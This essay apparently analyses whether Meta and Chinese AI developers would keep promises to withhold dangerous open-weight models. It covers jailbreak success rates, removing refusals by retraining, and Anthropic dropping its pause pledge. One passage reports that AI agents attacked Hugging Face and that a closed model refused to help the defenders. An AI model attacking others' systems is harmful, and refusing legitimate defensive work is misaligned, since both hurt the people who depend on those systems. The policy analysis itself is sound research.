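Now suppose that publishing the weights would pay much better than hosting the model, so a commercial developer would have only a 10 per cent chance of withholding it. Forty-five sincere developers still withhold the model, but only five commercial ones do. The probability that a developer who withholds is sincere rises to 45 out of 50, or 90 per cent. Sincere developers are as likely to withhold as before, but withholding is now stronger evidence of sincerity because commercial developers are less likely to do it.

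How much withholding changes an observer's estimate of sincerity depends on the ratio between the two probabilities of withholding, which is 9 to 7 in the first case and 9 to 1 in the second. A more sceptical observer, who starts with a 20 per cent probability of sincerity, reaches only 24 per cent in the first case but 69 per cent in the second.

Withholding several models may also be weaker evidence of sincerity than it seems. Applying the ratio of 9 to 7 once for each of three closed models would raise the probability of sincerity from 50 to 68 per cent, but this assumes that the three decisions are independent. If the company closed all three because it sells access to its newest models, one commercial policy explains them all, and the second and third decisions add very little evidence. Meta has kept several versions of Muse Spark and both Muse Wonder models private, and an observer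 shouldn't count each as independent evidence.

The April decision is much closer to the 9-to-7 case than to the 9-to-1 case. It is consistent with a company that keeps its promises even when doing so hurts it, but the decision may have hurt Meta only a little, or even helped it. Muse Spark Open is more informative because by October Meta had publicly promised the weights and had a newer model to sell, so a high rating would have hurt the company.

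### The conditions for the October release

Meta's *Muse Spark 1.1 Evaluation Report* (2026) records that in July Meta kept its high rating of chemical and biological risk for version 1.1 and found that it could no longer rule out high cyber risk either. On Cybench, a set of 40 hacking exercises, the model's first-attempt success rate had risen from 65.4 to 92.9 per cent in about three months. It still did poorly on harder tests such as CyScenarioBench, where it succeeded in 0.5 per cent of attempts, compared with 26 per cent for OpenAI's GPT-5.5.

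Muse Spark Open is based on version 1.2, with additional safety training for use outside Meta's controls, according to Arab48's *ميتا تتيح "ميوز سبارك" للتنزيل والتشغيل المحلي* (2026), which cites the technology site SiliconANGLE. The underlying model is unlikely to be much less capable than version 1.1. It also seems to fall within the scope of the April framework, which covers models at least as advanced as one that Meta has already found could contribute to a catastrophe without safeguards. The launch of Muse Wonder doesn't take it out of scope.

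Under the April text, Meta therefore had to rate the model, retrain it as an attacker would, and publish a new or updated report. The renamed framework that Meta used in October may or may not still contain these duties. If Meta dropped them in the six months after April, it should explain why to the public.

Meta has said the model met its thresholds for release. Mint reports Meta's statement that it added safety training because people can modify open models and run them on their own, and The Straits Times' *Meta unveils new ‘open’ AI model to rival Chinese competition* quotes its claim of "strong safeguards". Neither of them, nor Arab48 or CNA's *Meta releases open-weight Muse Spark model for coding, agentic tasks*, reports a risk rating for the open version, the result of any retraining by testers or an updated safety report. The comparisons with other models in this coverage concern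 coding and tool use, not biological weapons, and most of the figures come from Meta.

Meta's earlier reports can't fill the gap. Its July assessment concentrated on the API, and Meta treated the added risk there as an upper limit for its own products. That limit doesn't hold for someone who has the weights. Meta attributed the moderate rating in July to safeguards "tailored to the API deployment context".

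Meta has also written new reports for changes in a model's use that were much smaller than publishing its weights. It wrote one when it opened version 1.1 to developers, and another, the *Muse Spark Contemplating Safety and Preparedness Report*, for one mode of the original model, with tests chosen for that mode's use and abilities.

Meta may already have done part of the necessary test. For version 1.1, it measured the model's capabilities using a variant without refusal training. That variant is a reasonable stand-in for a copy whose refusals an attacker has removed, though an attacker could also train the copy on dangerous material. OpenAI's experiment with gpt-oss suggests that the variant's results could still give a fair first estimate. Meta found that version 1.1 posed a high risk without safeguards. The same should be true of Muse Spark Open after a user has removed its refusals,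 unless version 1.2 differs in some relevant way.

There are a few ways in which Meta could still have justified the release:

- It may have removed dangerous knowledge from the model, so that even a retrained copy no longer reaches the high threshold. The report should then show much lower scores in biology after retraining, including when testers give the model the missing texts.
- It may have found safeguards inside the weights that survive retraining. This would be an important technical advance, and other researchers would want to test it.
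- It may have decided that comparable open models already pose the same risk. The report should then name them and compare retrained versions on the dangerous tasks.
- It may have run harder tests and concluded that the earlier high ratings were too cautious. Since those ratings rested on risks that Meta could not rule out, better evidence could lower them legitimately.

If Meta's only answer is that it trained the model to refuse more reliably, the release is hard to reconcile with the April framework. Wang's June explanation would apply in October too, because Meta has no more control over downloaded weights now than it had in June.

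### Why Meta published the weights in October

Meta's own explanation is better safeguards, and the July report gives it some support. Automated attacks on the model's restrictions succeeded 25.2 per cent of the time against the original Muse Spark and 0.5 per cent of the time against version 1.1. In another test, which hid malicious instructions in material the model was working on, the success rate fell from 11.9 to 0.7 per cent. These are large improvements in three months. But all of these attacks use prompts or other inputs rather than retraining the model, so these results are much better evidence for the safety of the API than of the weights.

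Meta promised the weights within weeks but took more than two months. The delay could also be a sign of care, perhaps because Meta was testing the model or training it further. But Meta was also working with Apple to make the model run on two new Mac Studio computers, which could just as easily explain the extra time. Announcing the release in August also made it embarrassing to cancel. If the tests were not finished by then, the announcement put pressure on Meta's testers to find the model safe.

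A different explanation for the release is competition from Chinese open models. The Indian Express' *Meta’s open-weight gambit points to AI’s changing global play* describes it as an attempt to regain ground lost to them, and notes that Kimi K3, GLM 5.3 and Qwen3.8 all beat Muse Spark Open on a coding test. On a coding test in Meta's comparison, reported by Arab48, Muse Spark Open scored 76.4 and Kimi K3 scored 85. Wang has said that he wants the centre of open-source AI to remain in the United States and that he expects Chinese developers to use Meta's model.

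The strength of the Chinese models gave Meta a commercial and political reason to respond, and it may have reduced the marginal risk of another release. Either could have affected the decision. Meta's April comparison with open model A makes the reduction in marginal risk plausible, but coding scores can't confirm it.

The terms of the release suggest that Meta was also protecting its income. Financial Express' *Meta Muse Spark Open is trending on social media* reports that companies with more than $20 million in annual revenue need a separate agreement with Meta before they can sell access to the model through an API. Muse Glimmer came with a permissive Apache 2.0 licence. Meta could therefore win back developers with the larger model while limiting how much cloud companies earn from it. Such a licence does little to stop someone planning an attack, because attackers are unlikely to ask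 for permission.

Meta released the model once it had less to lose commercially. By 15 October its paying customers could use Muse Wonder, which Meta described as a frontier model, so releasing the weights of version 1.2 no longer gave away its best product. A developer acting on commercial interest would follow the same schedule, and one sincerely applying its own criteria could too, but only if its safeguards or the risk had also changed.

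Muse Wonder is a useful comparison. Help Net Security's *Meta outlines Muse Wonder safeguards for AI agents acting on your behalf* (2026) reports that Meta could not rule out high chemical and biological risk from the model without safeguards, and rated the remaining risk moderate or lower with them. Meta gave these ratings at launch and promised a full report soon. It was thus willing to state a high rating for a model it would host, the same week it published another model's weights.

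An observer shouldn't read much into a missing report in the first days after a release, because the April report also came late. Suppose, again with invented figures, that the chance of having published no rating by then is 60 per cent for a sincere developer and 80 per cent for a commercial one. The observer's belief that Meta is sincere then falls from the 56 per cent reached after the closed launch to 49 per cent. If there is still no rating after several months, and the chances of that are 10 and 60 per cent, the belief falls from 56 to 18 per cent. A detailed report with credible retraining results would raise it, especially if the report included findings that Meta would have preferred not to publish.

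## Judging Chinese developers' commitments

Chinese companies make many of the models that Muse Spark Open competes with, and the steps used to assess Meta can also be used to judge whether those companies would withhold a model. Most of them have published very little, so the judgment depends less on their wording than on their incentives, what they have done with particular models, and the Chinese state, which may be the one to withhold a model.

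### What each company has signed

Z.ai was the only Chinese company to sign the commitments at the Seoul summit in May 2024. According to Singer's *DeepSeek and Other Chinese Firms Converge with Western Companies on AI Promises* (2025), the organisers had approached others beforehand. That December, 17 Chinese companies signed a domestic text, the China AI Industry Alliance's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Commitments* (2024). The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a research institute under the industry ministry, runs the alliance's secretariat.

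| Company | At Seoul, May 2024 | Chinese alliance, December 2024 | Safety framework of its own |
|---|---|---|---|
| Z.ai | Signed | Signed | None by June 2026; co-wrote a general one in November 2026 |
| DeepSeek | Did not sign | Signed | None by June 2026 |
| Alibaba | Did not sign | Signed | None by June 2026 |
| MiniMax | Did not sign | Signed | None by December 2025 |
| Tencent | Did not sign | Signed | None by December 2025 |
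| Moonshot | Did not sign | Not among the first signatories | None by December 2025 |
| Xiaomi | Did not sign | Not among the first signatories | None by December 2025 |

The dates in the last column differ because the evidence comes from two sources. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) found no published framework at Z.ai, DeepSeek or Alibaba's cloud division as of 3 June 2026. For the other four companies, the best source is METR's 2025 list of developers with published frameworks, which includes no Chinese developer. Any of the four may have published a framework since then.

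Z.ai's record is the easiest to judge because it made the most definite promise. At the Seoul summit it promised to publish a safety framework by the Paris summit in February 2025, and sixteen months after Paris it still had not published one. Outsiders can establish this breach without access to the company's files. In October 2025, Elmgren, Singer and Guest wrote in *Is China Serious About AI Safety?* that no Chinese signatory had fulfilled its Seoul commitments.

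This failure also occurs outside China. The Future of Life Institute gave Mistral, another Seoul signatory, an F for its safety framework and the lowest overall mark of the nine companies in the index. Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud each got a D-minus for their frameworks, and DeepSeek got an F.

### The Chinese alliance's commitments

The companies that signed the alliance's text in 2024 promised to appoint someone responsible for safety, have specialists attack their models before each release or update, protect their data and infrastructure, and tell the public about a model's limits. The text's only clause on open models is that companies should "adopt appropriate safety measures for open-source initiatives".

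The duty to test covers models with published weights, so a signatory that released an untested model would break its promise. But a bad result does not oblige the signatory to do anything. A company could find that its model gives detailed help with a nerve agent, record the finding, publish the weights and still claim to have done what it promised. Signatories also promise to set "realistic safety risk baselines", but the text does not specify what should happen when a model falls short of one.

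Singer considers this the main difference from the Seoul text, which is built around red lines. He suggests that red lines may have looked too restrictive when the Chinese government wanted to show that it embraced AI.

In July 2025, CAICT and several partners presented an expanded version at the World Artificial Intelligence Conference in Shanghai on behalf of the China AI Safety and Development Association, a network of research institutes. The new version adds promises to assess how people might misuse advanced AI in high-risk settings and to cooperate internationally, but it still contains no threshold for withholding a model.

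Elmgren and colleagues describe this as a second round of commitments from which DeepSeek was "conspicuously absent". That may be a misreading, because CAICT's announcement, which Secrss (2025) reproduces in Chinese and English, lists no company signatories. A reader objected in a comment on their article that the document was a plan for future work, which no company had yet signed. The reader added that DeepSeek and others had just reported on how they were carrying out the 2024 commitments. Since there may not have been a list of signatories, DeepSeek's reported absence is poor evidence that it has turned away from safety.

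DeepSeek and Alibaba also helped draft ethics and safety guidelines that TC260, China's cybersecurity standards committee, issued in May 2026. The World Internet Conference (2026) reports that the committee calls them a "principle-based and reference technical document". The guidelines encourage open-source development and call for human control at key stages. The report gives no level of danger at which a developer should keep weights private.

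### The framework with red lines

Shanghai AI Laboratory, a government-supported institute that trains and tests models, has given the fullest Chinese answer to when a model should be withheld. With Concordia AI, it published a Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in July 2025 and a second version a year later. The framework defines red lines, which are outcomes nobody should accept, and yellow lines, which give early warning that a model is approaching one. The lines cover cyberattacks, biological and chemical weapons, large-scale manipulation and loss of control.

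The framework sorts models into three zones according to where they fall relative to those lines. Developers may deploy a green model with standard precautions. A yellow model needs stronger safeguards and specific authorisation. A red model calls for extraordinary measures, such as restricting development and deployment.

Much of what makes a yellow model acceptable in this scheme depends on hosting, for example checking who the users are and filtering what passes through the API. Tse and colleagues adapted the zones to open weights in November 2026:

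- **Green:** The developer may publish the weights. The remaining risk must be broadly acceptable even for copies that someone has maliciously retrained.
- **Yellow:** The developer restricts or staggers the release, for instance by hosting the model or giving the weights only to vetted researchers.
- **Red:** The developer suspends or postpones the release until it has evaluated the model again.

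The condition on green models is strict, and rightly so, because anyone can alter published weights. Read literally, it requires developers to withhold a model once it crosses the yellow line, well before it reaches the red one. But the options for yellow models include "staged or gradual release", and the last stage may be full publication. A developer could therefore publish a yellow model in steps without ever showing that it had become green.

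Tse and colleagues place a model by asking where people will use it, who might misuse it, what a well-resourced attacker could get out of it by retraining, and how well society could absorb the harm. A model crosses the threshold when the first three together exceed what society can absorb. They want developers to weigh these factors together and don't propose a separate test for each.

This is a sensible description of risk, but it leaves a lot of room for judgement. The same model could be acceptable in a country where every DNA supplier screens its orders and unacceptable where none does. Published weights are available in both countries at once, and Tse and colleagues don't specify whose resilience counts. A developer eager to publish could therefore assess the risk using its own country's resilience, although caution would require using that of the least prepared country.

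They also tie the amount of testing to how a model compares with the best closed models. A model that outperforms them should get an outside audit and the most intensive tests, while one well below them needs only a simplified evaluation. Chinese open models have usually trailed the frontier, so many would qualify for the simplified evaluation, although a model can trail in general ability and still be strong in one dangerous field.

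Both frameworks consist of recommendations and bind no one. Three Z.ai employees contributed to the November document, but it contains no pledge that Z.ai will follow it. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory, 2025) applied the first version's thresholds to a range of existing models and found none above a red line. This gave the thresholds some practical meaning but didn't test whether a developer would obey them.

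| Text | Who has undertaken to follow it | Threshold at which weights would be withheld |
|---|---|---|
| Seoul commitments, 2024 | Z.ai, among these seven, at the summit | Yes in principle, but each company sets its own, and Z.ai had published none by June 2026 |
| Chinese alliance's commitments, 2024 | Alibaba, DeepSeek, MiniMax, Tencent, Z.ai and twelve others | None |
| Expanded commitments, 2025 | No company listed | None |
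| Ethics and safety guidelines, 2026 | Nobody; they are for reference | None reported |
| Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia framework, 2025 and 2026 | Nobody; it is a recommendation | Red lines that lead to restrictions on deployment, not specific to weights |
| Tse and colleagues' open-weight framework, 2026 | Nobody; Z.ai helped to write it | Yes: suspend release at the red line, restrict it at the yellow |

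It is hard to hold a Chinese developer to its word because no company has signed any of the texts that contain a threshold. Z.ai has signed a promise to set one but has not done so.

### Why Chinese developers publish weights

Chinese developers publish their models' weights partly because they are short of computing power. A company that hosts a model needs chips for every user it serves, while one that publishes the weights leaves users to find their own. *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open-Weight Models* (Cheung and Wang, 2026) reports that Liang Wenfeng, DeepSeek's founder, told investors in May 2026 that China had five per cent of the computing power of the United States. It adds that the four largest US technology companies spent at least $350 billion on AI in 2025, while their Chinese counterparts spent less than $40 billion. Publishing also lets Chinese chipmakers tune their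 hardware to the model, and developers elsewhere improve it for free.

The same shortage may weaken safety testing. According to *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (Graylin, Triolo and colleagues, 2026), several people at Chinese laboratories said that a company short of chips is more likely to evaluate its models less thoroughly. They had an interest in saying so, because they want Washington to relax its export controls, but a laboratory short of chips could plausibly prefer to use them on its next model.

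Distrust abroad makes hosting even less attractive. Li Zixuan, a director at Z.ai, said in an interview quoted by Cheung and Wang that a Chinese company has to be open to enter the American market, because "people just don't accept your API". Z.ai kept its flagship model closed in 2024 and changed course after DeepSeek's success with R1. Li explained the business logic: "you need to expand the cake first and then take a bite of it".

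In the earlier inequality, this distrust raises B, the gain from publishing over the next-best option. If foreign customers refused the hosted service in the earlier invented example, so that hosting brought in $50 million instead of $200 million, B would rise from $500 million to $650 million, and the loss needed to make withholding worthwhile would rise from $1.5 billion to $2 billion. A developer that never promised to withhold anything can't be caught breaking that promise, so the term for a detected breach disappears and only H, the harm the release does to the developer itself, counts against publishing.

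Releasing open weights has won Chinese developers many users. Downloads of Chinese open models overtook those of American ones in 2025, Singapore's national AI programme built a model on Alibaba's Qwen, and users have made more than 100,000 derivatives of Qwen on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing weights. In China, however, Graylin and colleagues report that text-based services earn little, the number of competing models has fallen sharply in a year, and foreign customers provide a growing share of revenue. Offering a free download is one of the few ways a developer can get noticed among many cheap competitors.

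Stock-market listings give Chinese AI developers reasons both to release models openly and to keep them closed. Chinese AI firms are listing or preparing to list in Shanghai and Hong Kong, and Shanghai's STAR Market accepts companies that don't yet make a profit. A widely downloaded model helps such a company convince investors that it will grow. Once it has listed, shareholders will ask about revenue, which gives it a reason to keep its best model closed.

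There is little evidence on recruitment. Fame presumably attracts researchers, as Zuckerberg said of Llama. Chinese media reported a dispute at Alibaba in January 2026 in which technical staff wanted to release weights in full and managers prioritized API income. Cheung and Wang write that the dispute may have contributed to Zhou Jingren's departure as Alibaba Cloud's chief technology officer. But in May the World Internet Conference still described him as a partner and senior AI executive at Alibaba, so the episode doesn't show that a company loses its best people when it closes a model.

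Official approval is another reward. The Beijing Municipal Government's *Z.ai's GLM-5.2 Achieves Major Breakthrough* presents the free weights and permissive licence of GLM-5.2, Z.ai's previous model, as part of the achievement. DeepSeek is now partly state-owned, according to Graylin and colleagues, and intends to stay open. Its value depends less on sales than on its standing as a national champion and on expected state support.

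### Reasons to close, and the delay of GLM-5.3

Some Chinese developers keep models closed, mostly to earn money from them. ByteDance has never opened its Doubao models. Alibaba publishes most of the Qwen family but sells Qwen 3 Max only through its API. The heads of several laboratories told Graylin and colleagues that they saw this as a business decision, and neither company had to find its model dangerous to make it.

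Z.ai gave a different reason, safety, for holding back the weights of GLM-5.3, a model with strong hacking skills that it announced on 14 August 2026. In the meantime, selected security partners used the model in controlled settings. Gabriel Wagner of Concordia AI said that, to the best of his knowledge, no Chinese laboratory had publicly justified such a delay on safety grounds before, according to eWeek's *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity*. Wagner is well placed to know, but his organisation published its open-weight framework with Z.ai three months later.

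In the model card, Z.ai attributes the problem to cyber skills that developed faster than it expected. Cornelißen's *GLM-5.3* (2026) lists the company's own scores. On a test of finding software flaws, GLM-5.3 scored 84.5, up from its predecessor's 77.2 and slightly ahead of Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. On a test of exploiting flaws, it scored 54.4, up from 24.4 but still behind both. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that Z.ai had deliberately trained the model on such tasks, so the company can't have been wholly surprised.

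Z.ai released the weights on Hugging Face on 28 August, two weeks after the announcement and later than it had first planned. Tse and colleagues cite the case as an example of staged release done properly. The delay gave defenders some time, and at launch Z.ai published a ledger of 2,436 vulnerabilities in 269 open-source projects, which maintainers could begin to fix.

It is less clear that the two weeks made the model itself safer. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026), by researchers at Anthropic, a competitor, reports that simple techniques got past the model's safeguards in 64 to 100 per cent of simulated tests. To meet the standard that Tse and colleagues set for green models, Z.ai would have needed to show that even a maliciously retrained copy posed an acceptable risk. The scores on its model card measure ability, so they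 suggest a higher risk.

A two-week delay also costs a company little revenue and brings it a good deal of attention, so a developer guided only by commercial interest might well have done the same. The episode doesn't show that Z.ai would refuse to publish a model, but it still has some value as evidence. Z.ai missed the date it had set, gave a reason that drew attention to the danger of its product, and set a precedent that people can cite when its next model is more capable.

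### What Moonshot disclosed before publishing Kimi K3

Moonshot released Kimi K3, a model with 2.8 trillion parameters, on 16 July 2026 and uploaded the full weights on 27 July, a day ahead of schedule. The Wire China (2026) reports that within a day the model had displaced Fable 5 at the top of a widely watched ranking for coding websites. During the eleven days between release and upload, outsiders could still have influenced the decision to upload the weights if they had known enough about the model.

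To do that, they would have needed a release report that answered the questions set out earlier, and some idea of what result would have led Moonshot to stop. None of the texts above gave Moonshot a threshold to apply. The company isn't among the first signatories of the alliance's commitments, so it hadn't even promised to test its models before release.

The Wire China and Cheung and Wang give the model's size and ranking but no safety findings. Both pieces are about policy, so the omission is weak evidence that Moonshot disclosed nothing. Anyone judging the release should start with the model card and technical report, and check which safety results in them, if any, Moonshot had published by 27 July.

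The early upload is itself a small piece of evidence. A developer that announces a release date at launch and then uploads the model early has either finished its safety tests before launch or not made the release depend on them. If Moonshot had finished its tests by then, it should be able to produce the results easily.

In defence of releasing models this large, a senior engineer at Z.ai told Cheung and Wang that few people have the computing power to run them at a scale that would threaten China's security, and that the one country that does, the United States, already has better models. Even compressed to half a byte per parameter, Kimi K3 would take up 1.4 terabytes, far too much for an ordinary computer. But the argument covers only threats to China from states. A criminal group can rent hardware for a week, and a capable team can use a large model to train a smaller one that others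 can run.

### The state as the party that withholds

When Kimi K3 came out, Dean Ball, a former White House adviser who now works for OpenAI, wrote that he was surprised Beijing still allowed a Chinese company to publish such a capable model. If the government stopped such releases, the developers' own promises would matter much less. It was unsettled in the summer of 2026 whether the government would do this, and under what rule.

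China's current rules deal mainly with the content that models produce for the public. Since 2023, interim measures on generative AI have required checks on public services before and after launch, chiefly for prohibited and politically sensitive content. Regulators can use these measures to delay a hosted chatbot in China, but it is much less clear whether they apply to a company that uploads model weights to a foreign website.

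The rules require little on dangerous capabilities. Zhang Linghan, a law professor who has advised on Chinese AI regulation, said in an interview quoted in ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations* (2026) that they don't require regular adversarial testing and mainly rely on "the ethical conduct of frontier AI researchers and timely reporting to the government". TC260 has also published a series of AI safety governance frameworks. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) describes the second framework as the first authoritative Chinese discussion of the risks of open weights. The frameworks recommend that developers and open-source communities agree on shared rules, warn users and specify prohibited uses, but they are only guidance, and companies still decide whether to publish a model.

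Chinese scholars have proposed going much further. At a roundtable that the Supreme People's Court's intellectual property court held in May 2026, Chen Bing of Nankai University suggested three tiers:

- Developers of basic, general-purpose open models would only have to file them with regulators.
- Strategic and frontier models would need a security assessment and face export controls.
- Core technology that affects national security would in principle stay closed.

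Huang Li, whose research has state funding, wants a list of models whose weights nobody may publish. It would include any model that could help someone synthesise components of chemical or biological weapons or find flaws in computer systems. Z.ai could not have released GLM-5.3 under that rule, because the company had advertised thousands of flaws that the model found.

Cheung and Wang conclude from such proposals that Beijing is "converging" on tiered control, but their evidence supports a weaker conclusion. It is largely academic opinion and an explanation of the idea by a state broadcaster's commentary account, and they acknowledge that none of it had made it into legislation by August. The strongest sign is that the commerce ministry called in Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai to discuss limits on the most advanced models. Officials at those meetings also raised the possibility of treating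 leaks of AI technology as an offence under the National Security Law.

Developers at the Shanghai conference in July nevertheless reported no government pressure to close their weights. Graylin and colleagues suggest that the laboratories hadn't been told, that officials disagreed among themselves, or that the government had a narrower restriction in mind.

Xi Jinping's speech at that conference can support either forecast. He told the audience to "seize this rare, historic opportunity to encourage open-source", but also called for greater awareness of risk and for AI that stays safe and controllable. Kristy Loke, a contributor to Graylin and colleagues, sees openness as a long-term commitment that doesn't depend on publishing weights. She expects the government to prohibit clear misuse and explore levels of risk and testing before release, but thinks it has little incentive to impose a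 blanket ban.

The Chinese state has its own reasons to favor open weights. The government, banks and armed forces can run a downloaded model offline on secret data, and no foreign supplier can cut them off. These benefits are a weaker argument for public release than they seem, because a Chinese developer could give the weights to a ministry or bank without publishing them. Zhang Huibin, a Chinese legal scholar, adds that countries which adopt Chinese models will "naturally accept the technical standards and governance norms" that come with them. Gaining this influence abroad does require other countries to get the model.

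If the state withholds a model, its reasons may differ from those in a safety framework. An official who wants to keep an advantage over the United States would restrict the most capable model, while one who fears an epidemic would restrict the model most useful to a novice in a laboratory. That could be a small, specialised model with no strategic value, and export controls aimed at the most capable models could leave it available to download.

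### CAICT's tests and their effect

China has bodies that could supply the evidence for such decisions. In July 2025, one of them, CAICT, released ratings for 15 models from three companies: nine from Alibaba's Qwen family, four from Z.ai and two from DeepSeek.

| Rating | Models |
|---|---|
| Controllable risk | 1 |
| Low risk | 3 |
| Medium risk | 9 |
| High risk | 2 |

Eleven of the 15 models came out at medium or high risk. Jeff Ding, who writes ChinAI, treats these as tests of coding models, so a high rating doesn't mean that a model could help someone build a biological weapon. CAICT also keeps most of its reported results anonymous, which prevents outsiders from checking how a developer responded to a poor result.

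Ding's account mentions no release that a rating delayed or stopped, and the way the testing is set up makes such an effect unlikely. For the 2026 round, CAICT invited companies to register their models for testing in June and July, after which it would issue certificates and publish results. A company that expects a bad result can choose not to register, and companies can show certificates to customers but don't need them to release a model.

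Shanghai AI Laboratory has stronger technical skills but isn't much better placed as an evaluator. In the report by Graylin and colleagues, Paul Triolo finds little public evidence that the lab can legally demand a model before release or that its findings affect whether regulators approve one. The lab also trains models that compete with those it would evaluate.

### Would they stop?

The best argument that Chinese developers would withhold a model depends more on government pressure than on their consciences. Graylin and colleagues found that these developers generally treat safety as a matter of complying with the government. A company that does what regulators require would also withhold a model if they required it, and officials can summon executives to a ministry without proving a breach in court. H in the inequality may therefore be larger for a Chinese developer than for Meta, because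 it includes whatever officials might do to a company whose model caused a disaster.

Some people in China are also making the argument. Gu Lingyun of Peking University has pointed out that nobody can trace or recall weights after release, and Huang's list would make that concern grounds for a prohibition. The founding document of the China AI Safety and Development Association calls for early-warning thresholds for systems that could threaten humanity. Z.ai has delayed one model and helped write conditions for suspending others, and Alibaba has shown that a Chinese company can sell a leading model without publishing it.

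The case that they would not withhold a model starts from the same attitude to compliance. A developer that withholds models only when rules require it will publish if no rule applies. Regulators concentrate on content, and Graylin and colleagues found comparatively little attention to chemical and biological misuse. Safety plays no part in Li's explanation of why Z.ai became open, and the commercial need he describes would be just as strong if the next model were dangerous. His colleague claims that publishing large models changes little, which a developer could say about almost any release.

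Chinese developers can also point out that their open models have helped defenders. After OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026, a closed American model refused to help with the defence, so the defenders turned to GLM-5.2. A developer who saw this may sincerely believe that withholding the next model would do more harm than good.

For now, the second case is stronger. In the Chinese examples above, the developer either published the model within weeks or kept it closed to sell it. None permanently gave up a profitable release because of its test results, and the only delay that a developer justified by citing danger concerned hacking. No comparable example shows how any of the seven would treat a model that helped novices with biology.

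The companies also differ too much to share a single rating. Z.ai is the most likely to delay a release and explain why, but it is also the one known to have broken a promise. Alibaba is the most likely to keep a dangerous model closed, because it may want to keep it closed anyway. DeepSeek's choice may depend more on its state shareholders than on the commitments it signed. Moonshot and Xiaomi aren't listed as signatories to either set of commitments, so there is no text to compare with their conduct. If Z.ai adopted the framework it helped write, outsiders could hold a Chinese developer to its own threshold for withholding a model.

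## Finding what a broken commitment costs

A threshold restrains a developer only if the developer loses something by ignoring it. In the invented example used to test incentives, a developer gained by withholding a model only if it stood to lose more than $1.5 billion from a detected breach. The loss could be reputational or legal. Studies of voluntary promises give a rough idea of the reputational loss, and statutes set fairly exact limits on the fines.

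### The record of voluntary promises

Between July 2023 and July 2024, 16 AI companies, including Meta, made eight commitments to the White House. These included having specialists attack their models, protecting unreleased weights from theft and reporting publicly on what their models could do. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) looked for evidence that the companies had kept their commitments.

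The researchers divided the commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators. A company earned a point only if its own public documents, up to the end of 2024, showed that it had done what the indicator described. Two researchers separately scored all 480 combinations of company and indicator. They agreed on about three-quarters, and the whole team settled the rest by discussion.

The average score was 53 per cent. OpenAI came first with 83 per cent, Apple came last with 13 per cent, and Meta scored 67 per cent. The companies did worst on protecting weights, where 11 of the 16, including Meta, scored zero. Wang and colleagues put the average for weight security at 17 per cent in their abstract and 22.9 per cent in their results. Only the lower figure fits their other findings, because with 11 companies on zero and none of the other five above two-thirds, the average can't exceed 20.8 per cent.

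A company that normally releases its weights still needs weight security to keep a promise to withhold a model. If thieves copy the weights from its servers, the company no longer controls whether the model gets released.

A zero in this study means only that the researchers didn't find enough public evidence. Apart from the commitment on public reporting, the companies had never promised to publish proof, and a company has good reason not to describe its security in detail. Wang and colleagues also couldn't tell whether the promises had changed anyone's behaviour. Every company reported its models' capabilities, for example, but they probably would have done so anyway to attract customers.

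The highest average, 92 per cent, was for marking AI-generated sound and images, but many companies received credit only because they made no models of that kind. A promise to withhold a model can similarly look well kept only because the developer has never rated a model above its threshold.

None of the eight White House commitments was a promise to withhold a model, so the Seoul commitments are more relevant. Evidence about the Seoul commitments depends heavily on what companies report about themselves. The Future of Life Institute's November 2025 table lists xAI as having substantially implemented its safety framework, based on xAI's own survey response. The table also lists Z.ai's framework as published, but the institute's summer 2026 index contradicts this.

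For that index, seven experts graded nine companies. Meta rose from sixth place to fourth, with a D-plus, while xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral received an F. Meta gained at least one of those places because xAI fell from fourth to seventh. Meta also earned credit for a framework with more detail on how it identifies risks. Yet the Future of Life Institute lists Meta, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind among the companies that weakened or voided pledges to pause on their own if they approached a red line.

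The overall grade combines six subjects, including present-day harms and information sharing, so a company can climb the ranking while its promise to hold back gets weaker. The finding about pause pledges is more useful than Meta's fourth place in the ranking for judging whether the company would withhold a model.

### How Anthropic rewrote its pledge

Anthropic came first in the index. It doesn't publish the weights of its main models, but it had made the industry's best-known promise of restraint. Its Responsible Scaling Policy set capability levels and the safeguards each one required. Williams and Freund write in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that the policy included a commitment to pause if the safeguards were not ready. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes the original wording, under which the policy "implicitly requires us to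 temporarily pause training of more powerful models" in that case.

Anthropic (2026) announced a third version of the policy on 24 February, which dropped the commitment. Firstpost reports that the company blamed "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation in a statement to Business Insider. Anthropic also confirmed that it would no longer keep its promise to pause or delay new models when development got ahead of its safety measures.

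An Anthropic employee defended the change in a personal post, *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. The employee pointed out that Anthropic had always been able to revise the policy, and that the text had warned that Anthropic might drop key commitments if other developers didn't make similar ones. But the employee conceded that people could easily have got the impression that Anthropic was "binding ourselves to the mast", so that it couldn't change course later, and that Anthropic was responsible for that impression.

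One critic who replied to *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* on the forum LessWrong wrote that Anthropic's own staff had created the impression that the policy was binding. The critic said employees had told them more than a dozen times that it bound the company and that outsiders should hold Anthropic to it. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the blogger thezvi reports that many outsiders who follow the company closely think it broke its commitments. He asks, "If Anthropic can't make the commitment, why should anyone else?"

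The employee is right about the text, and the critic is complaining about what staff said, so both accounts can be true. Together they suggest that an outsider should give the amendment clause more weight than any employee's assurance. Anthropic's reasons for giving up the pledge included competition, which is what makes a pause difficult, so the company dropped it in the circumstances for which people had valued it.

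A serious argument for continuing to train is that if one laboratory stops and its rivals carry on, the danger may arrive at nearly the same time, with a less careful company in the lead. This argument does less to justify publishing weights, because a developer that withholds them can still host the model and continue its research.

A company that amends its promise in time never has to choose between keeping and breaking it. The change may also do the company little harm. Reviewers in the Future of Life Institute's index complained of a "moving goalpost", but Anthropic's overall grade in July 2026 was C-plus, the same as in the previous edition. Better work in other areas may have made up for the lost pledge. Even so, the unchanged grade is poor support for the idea that damage to reputation alone would cost a developer hundreds of millions of dollars.

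### California makes developers follow their own frameworks

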